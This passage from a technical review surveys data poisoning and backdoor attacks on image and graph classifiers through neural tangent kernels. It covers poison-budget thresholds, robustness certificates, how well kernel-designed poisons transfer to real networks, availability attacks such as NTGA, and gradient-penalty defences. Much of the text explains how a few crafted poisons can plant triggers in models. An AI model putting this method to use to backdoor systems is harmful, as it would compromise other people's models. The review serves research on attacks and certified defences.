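To activate the backdoor, they use the fact that multiplying an input by a positive number multiplies the output of such a network by the same number. If the output at $x_p$ is positive and doesn't change too sharply nearby, then for a large enough $\alpha$ the output at

$$x+\alpha x_p=\alpha\,(x_p+x/\alpha)$$

is positive too. The proof again depends on inputs of unrestricted length. It says little about short poisons, or about narrow networks whose features change freely.

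### A threshold for classifiers but not for regression

Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, study how much poison is needed to give a model a chosen set of weights $w$. Training can stop at $w$ only if the gradients of the clean and poisoned examples cancel there. If $g$ is the average gradient of the clean examples at $w$, and there are $\varepsilon$ poisoned examples per clean example, then the average gradient of the poisoned examples must be $-g/\varepsilon$, which grows as the share of poison shrinks.

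For least-squares regression, an example's gradient is $(w\cdot x-y)\,x$. If inputs and labels can take any value, this can be any vector, so every $w$ is reachable with an arbitrarily small share of poison. Adding regularisation does not alter this conclusion. In logistic regression, write $t$ for an example's margin, its label times $w\cdot x$. The component of its gradient along $w$ is then proportional to

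$$-\frac{t}{1+e^{t}},$$

which never falls below about $-0.28$. Poison can therefore produce $w$ only if

$$\varepsilon\ge\frac{w\cdot g}{0.28},$$

whenever $w\cdot g$ is positive. Lu, Kamath and Yu tested this on a two-dimensional data set on which clean logistic regression was 100% accurate. Their attack reduced the accuracy to zero once the share of poison reached the calculated threshold.

In one dimension, suppose every clean example has the input 1 and the label $+1$, and the attacker wants the weight $-1$, which misclassifies them all. With logistic regression, the attacker needs about 2.6 poisons per clean example. With squared loss and unrestricted labels, a 1% share of poisons can be enough, but some poisons must have labels of magnitude 28 or more.

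Classifiers trained with squared loss normally use labels of $+1$ and $-1$. The component of an example's gradient along $w$ is then $t(t-1)$, which can't fall below $-1/4$. With labels restricted to these values, the theorem of Lu, Kamath and Yu therefore also gives a threshold for squared loss, which here is 8 poisons per clean example. Regression differs from classification because its labels can be chosen freely, not because of squared loss itself. Hayase and Oh used labels of $\pm1$ with their NTK, so the unlimited sensitivity of regression doesn't explain why a few poisons could control the model.

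The threshold applies to exact weights, but many different weights can misclassify the same inputs. In the one-dimensional example, the weight $-0.001$ also misclassifies every clean example, and an attacker can make logistic regression learn it with only 0.18% poison. This requires poisons whose inputs are more than a thousand times as long as the clean ones. The threshold is therefore compatible with the theorem of Peinemann and colleagues, in which a single poison with a long input succeeds. If the poisons' inputs can't be longer than the clean ones, the attacker needs more poisons than clean examples to make the weight negative, under either loss.

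The thresholds also hinder backdoors much less than they hinder attacks that lower accuracy on clean data. For logistic regression, if the target model classifies every clean example correctly, $w\cdot g$ is negative and the threshold is zero. Squared loss behaves similarly when the target model fits the clean labels exactly, because the clean gradients are then zero. In the two-feature example without ridge, the backdoored weights $(-1,5)$ fit both the poison and every copy of the clean point, so the poison does not have to outweigh the clean data.

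Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence*, relate the number of poisons to the damage to the clean fit. For convex losses with suitable regularisation, they proved that adding poisons one at a time makes the model converge to any target weights that training could produce. After $T$ poisons, their bound on the remaining difference in loss includes the target model's excess loss, summed over all the clean data and divided by $T$. This summed excess grows with $n$ if the target model makes errors on a fixed share of clean examples, but it can stay small for a backdoor. They also derived a lower bound on how many poisons a chosen target requires.

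According to Lu, Kamath and Yu, their results extend to models with fixed nonlinear features, such as kernel methods, by replacing the input with its features. However, attacks on frozen feature extractors showed that an attacker can't always find an input that produces the desired features. Their threshold is therefore a lower bound for the NTK.

NTK calculations that assume squared loss may overestimate or underestimate the number of poisons needed against a network trained with cross-entropy, even if the network's kernel stays constant. Squared loss penalises predictions that are too far on the correct side, so clean examples continue to constrain the weights even when the model classifies them correctly. Under cross-entropy, this constraint weakens as confidence grows. A mislabelled example's gradient also grows with its error under squared loss, whereas the error factor in the cross-entropy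 gradient never exceeds 1.

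## Robustness guarantees for kernel models and wide networks

Researchers use kernel formulas both to determine when a few poisons can change a prediction and to prove that no poisoning within a given budget can do so. Such a proof is called a robustness certificate. The stability bound provides a certificate because it limits how far one training point can move any prediction, but this certificate is crude because the bound ignores where the test input lies relative to the training data. Newer methods search over every change the attacker may make and certify each test input separately. A certificate guarantees only that the prediction stays the same, not that it is correct, and it covers only the kinds of change included in the budget.

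### Turning training into constraints

Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, replace the network with a support vector machine (SVM), a kernel classifier trained with the hinge loss. They rely on a 2021 theorem by Chen and colleagues about infinitely wide networks that minimise

$$\tfrac12\|W\|^2+C\sum_i\max\big(0,\,1-y_i f(x_i)\big),$$

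where $W$ contains only the last layer's weights. Gradient descent then gives the same predictions as an SVM whose kernel is the network's infinite-width NTK. The penalty on the last layer is enough because the output is linear in those weights, so shrinking them by 1% shrinks the output by 1%.

The SVM's prediction at a test input $t$ is

$$f(t)=\sum_i y_i\,\alpha_i\,K(t,x_i),\qquad 0\le\alpha_i\le C .$$

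After training, the weight $\alpha_i$ of each training point depends on its margin $y_if(x_i)$. The weight is 0 if the margin is above 1, $C$ if it is below 1, and any value from 0 to $C$ if it is exactly 1. Because the training problem is convex, any weights that satisfy these conditions solve it. Gosch and colleagues can therefore replace the training run inside the attacker's problem with these conditions as constraints.

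The attacker in this method changes input features, and each change alters the kernel. Gosch and colleagues calculate a lower and an upper bound for every kernel entry over all permitted changes. If the attacker can change each of an input's $d$ coordinates by at most $\delta$, the inner product of two different altered inputs changes by at most

$$\delta\,\|x_i\|_1+\delta\,\|x_j\|_1+\delta^2 d ,$$

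where $\|x\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates. They carry this bound through the NTK formula.

The final problem is to move the prediction at $t$ as far as possible towards the other class, subject to the training conditions and the kernel bounds. This is a mixed-integer linear programme, in which some variables must be whole numbers. These variables record whether each training point's weight is 0, $C$ or in between, so 20 training points allow about 3.5 billion combinations. A solver works through these without trying each one. If the worst prediction it finds still has the original sign, the test input is certified.

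If the certificate fails, an attack may still not exist, because the method bounds each kernel entry separately and no single change to the data could push all the entries to their limits at once. For two inputs of length 1 with 384 equally large coordinates, changing each coordinate of both by up to 0.01 gives a bound of 0.43 on the change in their inner product. A poison's leverage often depends on much smaller differences between similarities, and separate bounds don't capture how those similarities change together.

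### Certificates for graph networks

The number of integer variables grows with the number of labelled examples, so Gosch and colleagues chose tasks with few labels. They classified nodes in graphs, such as papers linked by citations. A graph neural network combines each node's features with those of its neighbours. They compared several such networks with a multilayer perceptron (MLP), an ordinary network that ignores the links.

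The main data sets each contained two classes. Cora-MLb had 1,235 papers and WikiCSb had 4,660 nodes, with 20 labels in each. The experiments also used random graphs of 200 nodes with 80 labels. The attacker could alter between 1% and 100% of the eligible nodes, each by at most $\delta$. In the backdoor settings, the attacker could also alter the test node.

Even when the attacker could alter every labelled node, some predictions remained certified on Cora-MLb and WikiCSb. All the graph networks had higher certified accuracy (the share of test nodes whose predictions were both correct and certified) than the MLP. Altering only unlabelled nodes did not affect the MLP's training, which never used them. Most graph networks still had higher certified accuracy than the MLP for small changes, up to about $\delta=0.1$ on Cora-MLb. But on WikiCSb, altering 2% of the unlabelled nodes could greatly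 reduce the graph networks' certified accuracy.

Denser links raised certified accuracy against small changes and lowered it against large ones. Gosch and colleagues also attacked the SVMs directly, which gives an upper limit on their true robustness. The certificates were close to this limit for small $\delta$ but well below it for larger $\delta$. Part of the difference between architectures may therefore come from how tight the certificate is for each.

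### Exact certificates for altered labels

An attacker who changes only labels leaves the infinite-width NTK unchanged, because that kernel depends only on the inputs. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues, 2024) uses this to remove the approximation. The unknown quantities are now products of a weight and a label, and because each label is either $+1$ or $-1$, linear constraints can represent these products exactly. If the certificate fails, the solver finds a set of label changes within the budget that changes the SVM's prediction.

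This exactness depends on the kernel regime, because in a network that learns features, changing a label can also change the kernel, as it did in the adaptive kernels of Lauditi and colleagues.

Sabanayagam and colleagues found that letting an attacker flip a single label can greatly reduce the accuracy that can be guaranteed. On their version of Cora-MLb, again with 20 labels, certified accuracy under one flip was 79.1% for APPNP (the most robust graph network), 52.8% for GraphSAGE (another graph network), and 22.7% for the MLP. With four flips, they could not certify any prediction for any network. On Citeseer, a citation graph with six classes and 120 labels, one flip reduced the certified accuracy of a standard graph convolutional network (GCN) from 66% to 10.7%.

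These figures are for an attacker who can choose different labels to change for each test node, as in targeted poisoning. Sabanayagam and colleagues also calculated a collective certificate for an attacker who must use one set of label changes to alter as many predictions as possible. The table gives the percentage of predictions on Cora-MLb guaranteed to stay the same, whether or not they are correct. SGC is a GCN without the nonlinear activation.

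| Labels flipped, out of 20 | GCN | SGC | MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.4 | 88.8 | 66.0 |
| 2 | 55.6 | 63.2 | 44.0 |
| 3 | 46.8 | 49.6 | 40.0 |
| 4 | 43.6 | 46.0 | 38.8 |
| 5 | 43.6 | 45.2 | 37.6 |
| 6 | 41.6 | 42.0 | 34.4 |
| 10 | 8.4 | 8.4 | 17.2 |

With four flipped labels, the attacker can change any one prediction but can't change more than about 56% of the GCN's predictions at once. The percentages barely fall between three and six flips, and Sabanayagam and colleagues could not explain why. They consider the collective certificate more realistic because developers usually train a model once and use it on many inputs. The individual certificate is the relevant one when an attacker targets a single input.

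### Larger data sets

The exact method becomes impractical beyond a few hundred labelled examples. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) presents a faster version that also covers networks trained on a regression loss, which correspond to kernel regression. Under certain conditions, its running time grows only polynomially with problem size, so it can handle the MNIST and CIFAR-10 image datasets.

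Kernel regression makes label changes easy to analyse because its predictions are linear in the labels. Suppose that five training points with labels of $\pm1$ contribute 0.30, 0.25, 0.15, 0.10 and $-0.10$ to a prediction of 0.70. Flipping a label reverses the sign of its contribution. The most damaging single flip lowers the prediction to 0.10, and adding the next most damaging flip lowers it to $-0.40$. Sorting the contributions therefore proves that no single flip can change the prediction's sign, but that some pairs can.

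Mohgaonkar and colleagues combine these certificates with an older defence that splits the training set into separate parts, trains a model on each and takes a majority vote. The usual guarantee assumes that one flipped label can change a model's vote. Suppose that ten models vote 8 to 2 and that ties go to the original class. An attacker must change four votes, so the usual guarantee covers up to three flipped labels. If a kernel certificate shows that changing any model's vote takes at least 40 flips, the attacker needs at least 160, and the guarantee covers up to 159.

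At the median CIFAR-10 test image, ten parts with kernel certificates withstood up to 26.5% more label flips than 1,000 parts with the usual guarantee. This result is for infinitely wide networks. For finite ones, Mohgaonkar and colleagues used a method by Sosnin and colleagues that bounds how far poison can move the weights during training. It avoids the infinite-width approximation, but they describe its bounds as very loose and often useless after a few training steps, and researchers had tested it only on small MLPs.

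### From the kernel to a finite network

For an SVM with the NTK as its kernel, the certificates hold with certainty, and the equivalence theorem extends them to infinitely wide networks. For a finite network whose narrowest layer has width $w$, both Gosch and colleagues and Sabanayagam and colleagues state that its output differs from the SVM's by an amount of order

$$\frac{\ln w}{\sqrt w}.$$

According to Sabanayagam and colleagues, the probability over the random initial weights is at least $1-e^{-\Omega(w)}$. The chance of failure therefore falls at least exponentially with the width $w$, at an unspecified rate.

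To transfer a certificate, this difference must be smaller than the distance between the worst certified prediction and zero. If the worst prediction is 0.05 and the hidden constant is 1, the network needs a width of about 46,000. However, the appendix of Sabanayagam and colleagues gives a more detailed bound that shrinks much faster, as

$$\frac{R^{3L+1}\rho\,\ln w}{C\,w},$$

where $L$ is the depth, $R$ limits how far the weights move in training, and $\rho$ limits the slope of the activation function. If everything except $\ln w/w$ is set to 1, a width of about 90 is enough. But with $R=10$ and one layer, the factor $R^{3L+1}$ alone is 10,000. Sabanayagam and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can calculate the bound for a given network, because the literature does not provide the constants. The required width is therefore unknown.

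The bound must also hold for every poisoned data set that the certificate covers. Flipping up to three of 20 labels gives 1,351 possible sets of labels, and continuous changes to features give infinitely many data sets. A bound that holds with high probability for one data set may not hold with high probability for all of them at once. This matters most if the attacker knows the initial weights and can look for a data set on which the approximation fails.

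Practical networks often don't meet the general conditions for the kernel regime, and the equivalence with an SVM also requires the hinge loss with its penalty on the last layer. The detailed bound assumes a smooth activation function, but most of the certified networks use ReLU, which isn't smooth. Both studies calculated all their results in the infinite-width limit, so they did not test whether finite networks kept the certified predictions. In Liu and colleagues' regression experiments, even networks of width 10,000 differed noticeably from their kernels.

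Sabanayagam and colleagues say that the certificate becomes "incomplete" for a network that is not wide enough. An incomplete certificate normally misses some robust predictions but is never wrong about those it certifies. The problem here is more serious, because poison could change a certified prediction if the network differs too much from the SVM. Conversely, label changes that defeat the SVM may fail on the network.

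### Limits that apply to every learner

Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022), in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, ask how well any learning method could do. Their attacker knows the test input, replaces a fraction $\eta$ of the training examples with arbitrary ones, and succeeds if the prediction is wrong. The answer depends on the VC dimension $d$ of the hypothesis class (the set of classifiers under consideration). This is the largest number of inputs to which the class can assign every possible combination of labels. If some classifier in the class makes no errors on clean data, the lowest error that a learner can guarantee is

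$$\varepsilon=\Theta(d\,\eta),$$

which means that it is proportional to $d\eta$, up to constant factors.

An example shows why no learner can do better. Suppose the training set has 100,000 examples and the attacker can replace 100 of them, or 0.1%. Ten rare kinds of input each have about 90 training examples, and the hypothesis class allows any combination of labels for them. An attacker who knows which of these kinds the target belongs to can reverse the labels of all the examples of that kind. The poisoned data then look exactly like clean data for which the opposite label is correct, so the learner can't tell which label is right. The ten kinds make up about 0.9% of all inputs, nine times the poison fraction.

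A small fraction of poisoned examples can determine an individual prediction, because only a few training examples may contain information about that input. Poison that makes up 0.1% of the data set can include all the examples relevant to that input. In a kernel model, an input with few relevant training examples has a large residual similarity to itself, so a poison can have high leverage on its prediction.

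A learner can approach the limit by voting. Suppose it faces the same 100 poisons and trains 400 models on separate blocks of 250 examples. The poisons can affect at most 100 models, so the vote can be wrong only if at least 100 models trained on clean blocks also misclassify the target. A good learner with 250 clean examples has an error of order $d/250$, and the share of inputs on which at least a quarter of the models are wrong is at most four times that. With half as many poisons, the blocks can be twice as large, which halves the bound.

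Hanneke and colleagues also show that their learner can certify its predictions on all but a fraction of roughly $\varepsilon$ of test inputs against the replacement of about $\eta n$ of the $n$ training examples. The learner does not output a classifier from the original class. For a learner that must output a single linear classifier on $d$-dimensional inputs, they prove a weaker guarantee of order $d^3\eta$. If even the best classifier in the class makes errors on clean data, they achieve an error of a constant multiple of that classifier's error plus a term of order $d\eta$. They prove that for any deterministic learner there are cases in which an attacker can raise the error to at least twice that of the best classifier, even when the class contains only two functions.

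For large models, the limit quickly becomes uninformative. Linear classifiers on the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image have a VC dimension of 3,073, so $d\eta$ reaches 1 with about 16 poisons among 50,000 images. The VC dimension of a neural network typically grows at least in proportion to its number of weights, so for a network with millions of weights a single poison is enough to push $d\eta$ above 1. The lower bound is for the least favourable data distribution, and real images may be much easier to learn, so this doesn't mean that one poison controls every such network.

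A kernel certificate covers one prediction and one data set. Its guarantee for a finite network depends on an approximation error that nobody has calculated. The robustness limit from Hanneke and colleagues needs no such approximation and applies at every width, whether or not the network learns features. So if an attacker can replace the few training examples that are informative about an input, feature learning can't protect the prediction on that input. However, the guarantee that matches this limit is for a specially designed learner, and a network trained by gradient descent may be much easier to poison.

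## Whether poisons designed on a kernel work on trained networks

A robustness certificate for a kernel model applies to a finite network only if the network stays close enough to its kernel. Attacks designed on a kernel also depend on the network staying close, but this is easier to test with attacks because researchers can design poison points on the kernel, train a network on the poisoned data, and count how many triggered inputs the network misclassifies.

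Hayase and Oh did this with their truck-and-deer classifier, a WideResNet-34-5, which is a 34-layer image-recognition network with shortcut connections and five times the usual number of channels. They designed the poisons on the NTK of a network fully trained on clean data. They compared these with ordinary poisons, which are randomly chosen trucks with the full-strength trigger and the label "deer". The table gives the percentage ASR on unseen trucks with the striped trigger. Without poison, the ASR was 5.5%.

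| Poison points | Designed poisons, kernel model | Designed poisons, network | Ordinary poisons, network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.2 | 11.0 | 5.9 |
| 10 | 95.2 | 72.1 | 21.3 |
| 30 | 96.4 | 90.7 | 49.6 |
| 300 | – | – | 89.3 |

The single poison that controlled the kernel model had little effect on the network. An attacker needed tens of poisons to backdoor the network reliably, but 30 poisons are still less than 0.4% of the 8,000 training images, and they worked about as well as 300 ordinary poisons. The kernel therefore greatly underestimated how many poisons the network would need, but it was useful for finding effective ones.

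The ASR on the kernel was also a poor predictor of the ASR on the network. Increasing the number of poisons from 10 to 30 raised the ASR by about one percentage point on the kernel and almost 19 on the network, so an attacker who looked only at the kernel would have underestimated the benefit of adding poisons.

The 72.1% figure for ten poisons is uncertain, because a separate table in Hayase and Oh, on attackers with partial knowledge, lists an ASR of 96.3% for what appears to be the same case. The lower figure fits the other results better, since 96.3% would exceed both the network's 90.7% with thirty poisons and the kernel's own 95.2%. If 96.3% is correct, ten poisons designed on the kernel work at least as well on the network. The discrepancy doesn't affect the result for a single poison.

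One possible reason why the gap narrows with more poisons is that faint poisons are the most sensitive to errors in the kernel. In the earlier example without ridge, the clean point has features $(1,0)$ and label $-1$, the target has features $(1,0.4)$, and the poison has features $(1,e)$ and label $+1$. Suppose that the real network also has a third feature, which the kernel leaves out, and that this feature is 0.3 for the poison and zero for the other two inputs. The poison's leverage on the target then falls from $0.4/e$ to

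$$\frac{0.4\,e}{e^2+0.09}.$$

For a faint poison with $e=0.1$, the leverage falls from 4 to 0.4, below the 0.5 needed to change the target's class. For a stronger perturbation with $e=0.4$, it falls only from 1 to 0.64, and the attack still succeeds. Hayase and Oh's perturbations were faintest when there were the fewest poisons, so the kernel calculation would be least reliable for the smallest budgets, which agrees with the results in the table.

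### Failure near the training images

Hayase and Oh repeated the experiment with a small checkered patch as the trigger. This time they also reported the ASR on the design images, which are the triggered copies of training images that the optimiser used to create the poisons. All figures are percentages.

| Poison points | Kernel, design images | Kernel, unseen images | Network, design images | Network, unseen images | Ordinary poisons, network, unseen images |
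|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99.9 | 74.1 | 0.9 | 13.8 | 7.1 |
| 10 | 99.0 | 79.8 | 37.7 | 36.0 | 9.8 |
| 30 | 93.8 | 82.3 | 66.8 | 65.5 | 20.6 |

With this trigger, designing the poisons reduced the number needed by a factor of less than about three, compared with ten for the stripes. On the network, 100 ordinary poisons reached 73.4%, more than the 65.5% that 30 designed ones achieved. The local optima that Hayase and Oh suspected with this trigger may explain part of the difference between the triggers.

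With three poisons, the attack succeeded on 99.9% of the design images under the kernel but on only 0.9% in the network. That 0.9% is lower than the 6.2% of unseen triggered images that a network trained without poison assigned to the attacker's class. Adding more poisons reduced the kernel's ASR on the design images to 93.8% and raised the network's to 66.8%.

Kernel models usually do better on the images used to fit them than on new ones, and the attack on the kernel likewise worked better on the images used to design the poisons. With only a few poisons, the attack on the network worked better on new images. Hayase and Oh believe that a network's predictions are harder to influence near its training points. The network was trained on the clean version of every design image with the correct label, which may have kept its prediction for the triggered copy from changing. Hayase and Oh describe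 the transfer from kernel to network as an open problem.

This is a significant failure of the kernel approximation, because a faint poison works through the steep slope that the kernel model fits between it and a nearby clean point. If the trained network's output changes less steeply there, or bends back before it reaches the target, the poison is much less effective. The success rates alone can't show which of these happened.

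### Which kernel the attacker uses

The success of the striped poisons depended on the kernel that Hayase and Oh had designed them on. They compared three kernels, with ten poisons in each case:

| Kernel used to design the poisons | ASR on the network |
|---|---|
| NTK of the network after training on clean data | 72.1% |
| Infinite-width NTK | 23.1% |
| NTK of the network at initialisation | 11.3% |
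| None (ordinary poisons) | 21.3% |

The three kernels would be nearly the same for a very wide network in the kernel regime, so the choice between them would hardly matter. The large differences in the table are therefore evidence that this network was not in the kernel regime. The poisons worked well on their own kernels, so the optimiser does not explain the differences.

Poisons designed on the infinite-width NTK worked almost no better than adding the trigger to random trucks, and those designed on the NTK at initialisation worked worse. The NTK at initialisation depends on one random draw of the weights, so some of the weaknesses that the optimiser exploits may be specific to that draw and disappear during training. The infinite-width kernel averages over such draws, which could explain why it did better.

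Hayase and Oh also tried kernels from different stages of training. The poisons' success on the network, measured on the design images, rose sharply when the kernel used the weights after one pass through the data instead of the initial weights, and kept improving until training converged. Consistent with this, two earlier studies of the empirical NTK, by Fort and colleagues in 2020 and Long in 2021, found that the kernel's accuracy on test images rises quickly at first and more slowly later.

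The clean network's kernel probably helped because the victim trains on almost the same data. Ten poisons leave more than 99.8% of the training images unchanged, so the victim is likely to learn similar features, even though its kernel changes greatly during training. The calculation works as an approximation around the end of training, not for the reason the theorems on wide networks give. It omits any feature that the network learns only because of the poison.

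These results also affect how well the robustness certificates apply to ordinary networks. The certificates use the infinite-width NTK, and for this classifier, poisons designed on that kernel were about as effective as ordinary ones. A failed attack doesn't contradict a certificate, which only guarantees that attacks will fail. But the infinite-width model and the network clearly had different weaknesses, so a proof that covers the model's weaknesses may miss some of the network's.

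The attacker in these experiments knew a lot, including the network's architecture and training data. The attacker needs both to train a copy of the victim on clean data and compute its kernel. An attacker who knows less could use the infinite-width NTK of a similar architecture, but that kernel offered almost no advantage here.

### One poison in a different network

Hayase and Oh also attacked ConvNeXt-tiny, a more recent convolutional network with about 28 million weights, trained to distinguish two ImageNet classes, slot machines and Australian terriers. They either trained the network from scratch on the two classes or fine-tuned a version pretrained on ImageNet. The table gives the ASR for a striped trigger, in per cent.

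| Poison points | From scratch, designed | From scratch, ordinary | Pretrained, designed | Pretrained, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 100 | 46 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | – | 78 | 60 | 16 |
| 10 | – | 94 | 96 | 74 |
| 30 | – | 96 | 100 | 92 |

When the network was trained from scratch, a single designed poison backdoored it completely. Not all finite networks, therefore, resist a lone poison the way the truck-and-deer classifier did. However, one ordinary poison raised the ASR from 10% to 46%, so this network was vulnerable even to a poison that wasn't designed on a kernel.

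The fragility may be due to the small amount of data. Two ImageNet classes contain at most about 2,600 training images, a third of the number in the truck-and-deer set, and a network that starts from random weights has to learn all its features from them. A regular stripe pattern is probably easier to learn than the appearance of a terrier. Clean accuracy stayed above 90% for networks trained from scratch and was at least 99% with pretraining, which suggests the pretrained network had much better features for the real task.

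Pretraining made the network more resistant, since the single designed poison failed on every test image. Huang and colleagues found the opposite in *MetaPoison*, where fine-tuned networks were easier to poison than networks trained from scratch. Their attack targeted one chosen photograph, and their networks trained from scratch used all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images. The two comparisons therefore differ in both the kind of attack and the amount of data, and neither establishes a general rule about pretraining.

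The ConvNeXt results do not show how much an attack's success rate drops from the kernel to the network, because they include only the network's rates. The poison that failed on the pretrained network may also have failed on its kernel. The results therefore cannot test the argument that poisons should transfer better to a fine-tuned network because fine-tuning is lazier than training from scratch.

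The figures are also imprecise because they are based on 50 test images. Each image counts for two percentage points, and the standard error of the 60% result is about seven points, not counting variation between training runs. Designed poisons still had a clear advantage on the pretrained network at three and ten poisons. Ten designed poisons did slightly better than 30 ordinary ones.

### Altering every training image

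Researchers had used the NTK to design poisoned data for neural networks before Hayase and Oh. *Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks* (Yuan and Wu, 2021) presents an availability attack that slightly changes the training images and keeps their labels. The attack is partly meant for protection, since people could use it on photographs they publish to make them useless to anyone who trains on them without permission. The attacker doesn't need to know which network the victim will use.

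The attack, known as NTGA, uses the average prediction of an infinitely wide network in place of the victim's training run. Training errors shrink as $e^{-\eta Kt}$, so if the initial output is zero, the prediction after training time $t$ is

$$f_t(x)=K(x,X)\,K(X,X)^{-1}\big(I-e^{-\eta K(X,X)\,t}\big)\,y .$$

The attacker looks for small changes to $X$ that give this model a high error on clean validation images. As $t$ grows, the formula approaches kernel regression without a ridge penalty. A smaller $t$ represents a victim who stops training earlier.

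NTGA tests whether poisons designed on an infinite-width kernel also harm finite networks, but not how few points can control a network, because it alters the whole training set. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks* (Hapuarachchi and Xiong, 2026) reviews this evidence and adds experiments that train two networks on versions of CIFAR-10 altered by NTGA and by seven rival methods. The table gives the networks' accuracy on clean test images, so a lower figure means a stronger attack.

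| Method | ResNet50, ordinary training | VGG19, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| NTGA | 55.3% | 83.4% |
| DeepConfuse | 40.2% | 84.9% |
| Error-minimising noise | 30.8% | 72.4% |
| Error-maximising noise | 76.6% | 85.1% |
| Robust error-minimising noise | 52.9% | 51.1% |
| Synthetic noise | 47.3% | 85.8% |
| One-pixel shortcut | 32.2% | 12.2% |
| Autoregressive noise | 58.0% | 79.9% |

Five of the seven competing methods lowered ResNet50's accuracy more than NTGA did. Two of those five, synthetic noise and the one-pixel shortcut, generate their changes without using a model. The damage that NTGA does to an unfamiliar network is therefore not in itself evidence that the kernel describes that network well.

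The exact ranking of the methods is less certain. Hapuarachchi and Xiong used each method's default or best settings, so the methods were not necessarily allowed changes of the same size. They also point out that earlier comparisons disagree about whether error-maximising noise is stronger than NTGA. Yuan and Wu found NTGA stronger than DeepConfuse when the attacker did not know the victim's network, but Hapuarachchi and Xiong found the opposite.

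Several findings suggest that NTGA works by adding a simple pattern to the images in each class, which the network learns instead of the objects in the pictures. Hapuarachchi and Xiong fitted logistic regression to the pixels of the altered training images, and it classified 99.8% of them correctly, compared with 48.0% of the clean images. They also cite a 2023 study by Sandoval-Segura and colleagues, in which removing linear patterns from NTGA images raised the accuracy of a ResNet-18 from 40.8% to 82.2%. Most models could learn such a pattern, whether or not they are in the kernel regime.

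This explanation does not cover every attack in the table. Logistic regression was hardly better on images with autoregressive noise than on clean ones, yet that noise reduced ResNet50's accuracy almost as much as NTGA. This kind of poisoning therefore does not require linear patterns, though they probably account for most of NTGA's effect.

Changing how the victim trains the network can also remove the damage. In adversarial training, the victim slightly alters each image during training in the way that most increases the error, then trains on the result. Trained this way on NTGA images, VGG19 reached 83.4% accuracy, close to the roughly 85% it reaches with clean data. Hapuarachchi and Xiong report that converting images to greyscale and compressing them as JPEG files also weaken NTGA. Such steps overwrite the faint patterns, and the network no longer trains on the data the attacker used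 in the calculation.

However, adversarial training did not defeat every attack. VGG19 reached only 12.2% accuracy against the one-pixel shortcut (guessing among ten classes would give 10%) and 51.1% against robust error-minimising noise. That noise is generated with a network that itself undergoes adversarial training. Hapuarachchi and Xiong suggest that NTGA could also be improved by designing its changes against an adversarially trained model. But no formula comparable to the kernel one gives the result of adversarial training directly, so such an attack would lose some of the convenience of kernels.

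### Test-time attacks and synthetic training sets

Tsilivis and Kempe used the NTK in 2022 to calculate adversarial examples, which are test images with small changes that make an already trained model misclassify them. According to Hapuarachchi and Xiong, these images were almost as effective as those made by one of the strongest standard methods, and they fooled several types of network. The NTK can therefore identify changes to a test image that trained networks are sensitive to. This is not evidence about poisoning, because the attack leaves the training data unchanged and its success does not depend on predicting how a network would respond to different training data.

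In 2020, Nguyen, Chen and Lee introduced Kernel Inducing Points, a method that changes training data with the opposite aim to an attacker's. It replaces a large training set with a much smaller synthetic one and adjusts the synthetic images until kernel regression trained on them classifies the original images well. They reported that the synthetic sets were also useful for training finite networks, including networks outside the kernel regime.

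This shows that training images optimised on a kernel can carry useful information over to a network. It is weaker evidence that a few poisons hidden in a normal data set would also transfer, because the synthetic images are the network's only training data, whereas ten poisons among 8,000 images have to overcome the influence of many clean examples. The small size of the synthetic sets may also help the transfer, since Lee and colleagues observed that the gap between a network and its linearisation grows with the amount of data.

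Designing a useful synthetic training set also requires less accuracy from the kernel than targeted control does. The set can be useful if it teaches the network the general appearance of each class, even when many individual predictions differ from the kernel's. In a backdoor attack, the features that distinguish a triggered image from a clean one may be very small, and the attack fails if the kernel doesn't model their effect correctly.

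### Testing a defence suggested by kernels

Granziol tested the kernel theory differently, by using it to predict how a defence would work and then applying that defence to networks with ordinary triggers, such as a small L-shaped mark, rather than poisons designed on a kernel. The defence is the penalty on the input gradient described earlier, which discourages the model from reacting strongly to small changes in an image.

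In kernel regression, he represents the effect of the penalty by adding a matrix to the usual equation for the weights $a$ on the training points:

$$(K+\lambda I+\kappa G)\,a=y .$$

Here $\kappa$ is the strength of the penalty, and $G$ measures how steeply the kernel changes at the training points. A larger $\kappa$ reduces the model's capacity to fit its training data. For kernels such as the Gaussian, the penalty on a pattern grows with the square of its frequency, so fitting opposite labels on two nearly identical inputs incurs a large penalty.

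The table gives the full comparison for his 110-layer network with 2% poison and with random cropping and flipping of the images during training.

| Penalty strength | Accuracy, 90 passes | ASR, 90 passes | Accuracy, 450 passes | ASR, 450 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 80.9% | 82.1% | 84.2% | 88.2% |
| 30,000 | 79.2% | 72.0% | 82.3% | 82.0% |
| 100,000 | 75.2% | 6.6% | 79.1% | 70.7% |

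As the theory predicts, a stronger penalty made the attack less successful, but it also reduced the network's accuracy on clean images. After 90 passes through the data, raising the penalty from 10,000 to 30,000 lowered accuracy by 1.7 percentage points and the attack success rate by 10. Raising it further to 100,000 lowered accuracy by another 4.0 points and the attack success rate by another 65. The second increase reduced the attack success rate much more for each point of accuracy lost, but only when training was short.

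Granziol argues that longer training improves the trade-off between accuracy and safety, but the figures support this only weakly. With the strongest penalty and 450 passes, the network had almost the same accuracy and ASR as with the middle penalty and 90 passes, so longer training gained nothing in that comparison. At an ASR of about 82%, however, longer training raised accuracy from 80.9% to 82.3%. Granziol also says that combining the penalty with random alterations of the images produced the first networks known to be immune to data poisoning, but an ASR of 70.7% after longer training contradicts a claim that broad.

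The theorem implies that the penalised model fits its training data less closely, which doesn't necessarily make it less accurate on new data. A moderate ridge penalty, for example, can improve accuracy on test images when the training labels are noisy. In these experiments, however, Granziol found that a stronger penalty always reduced test accuracy.

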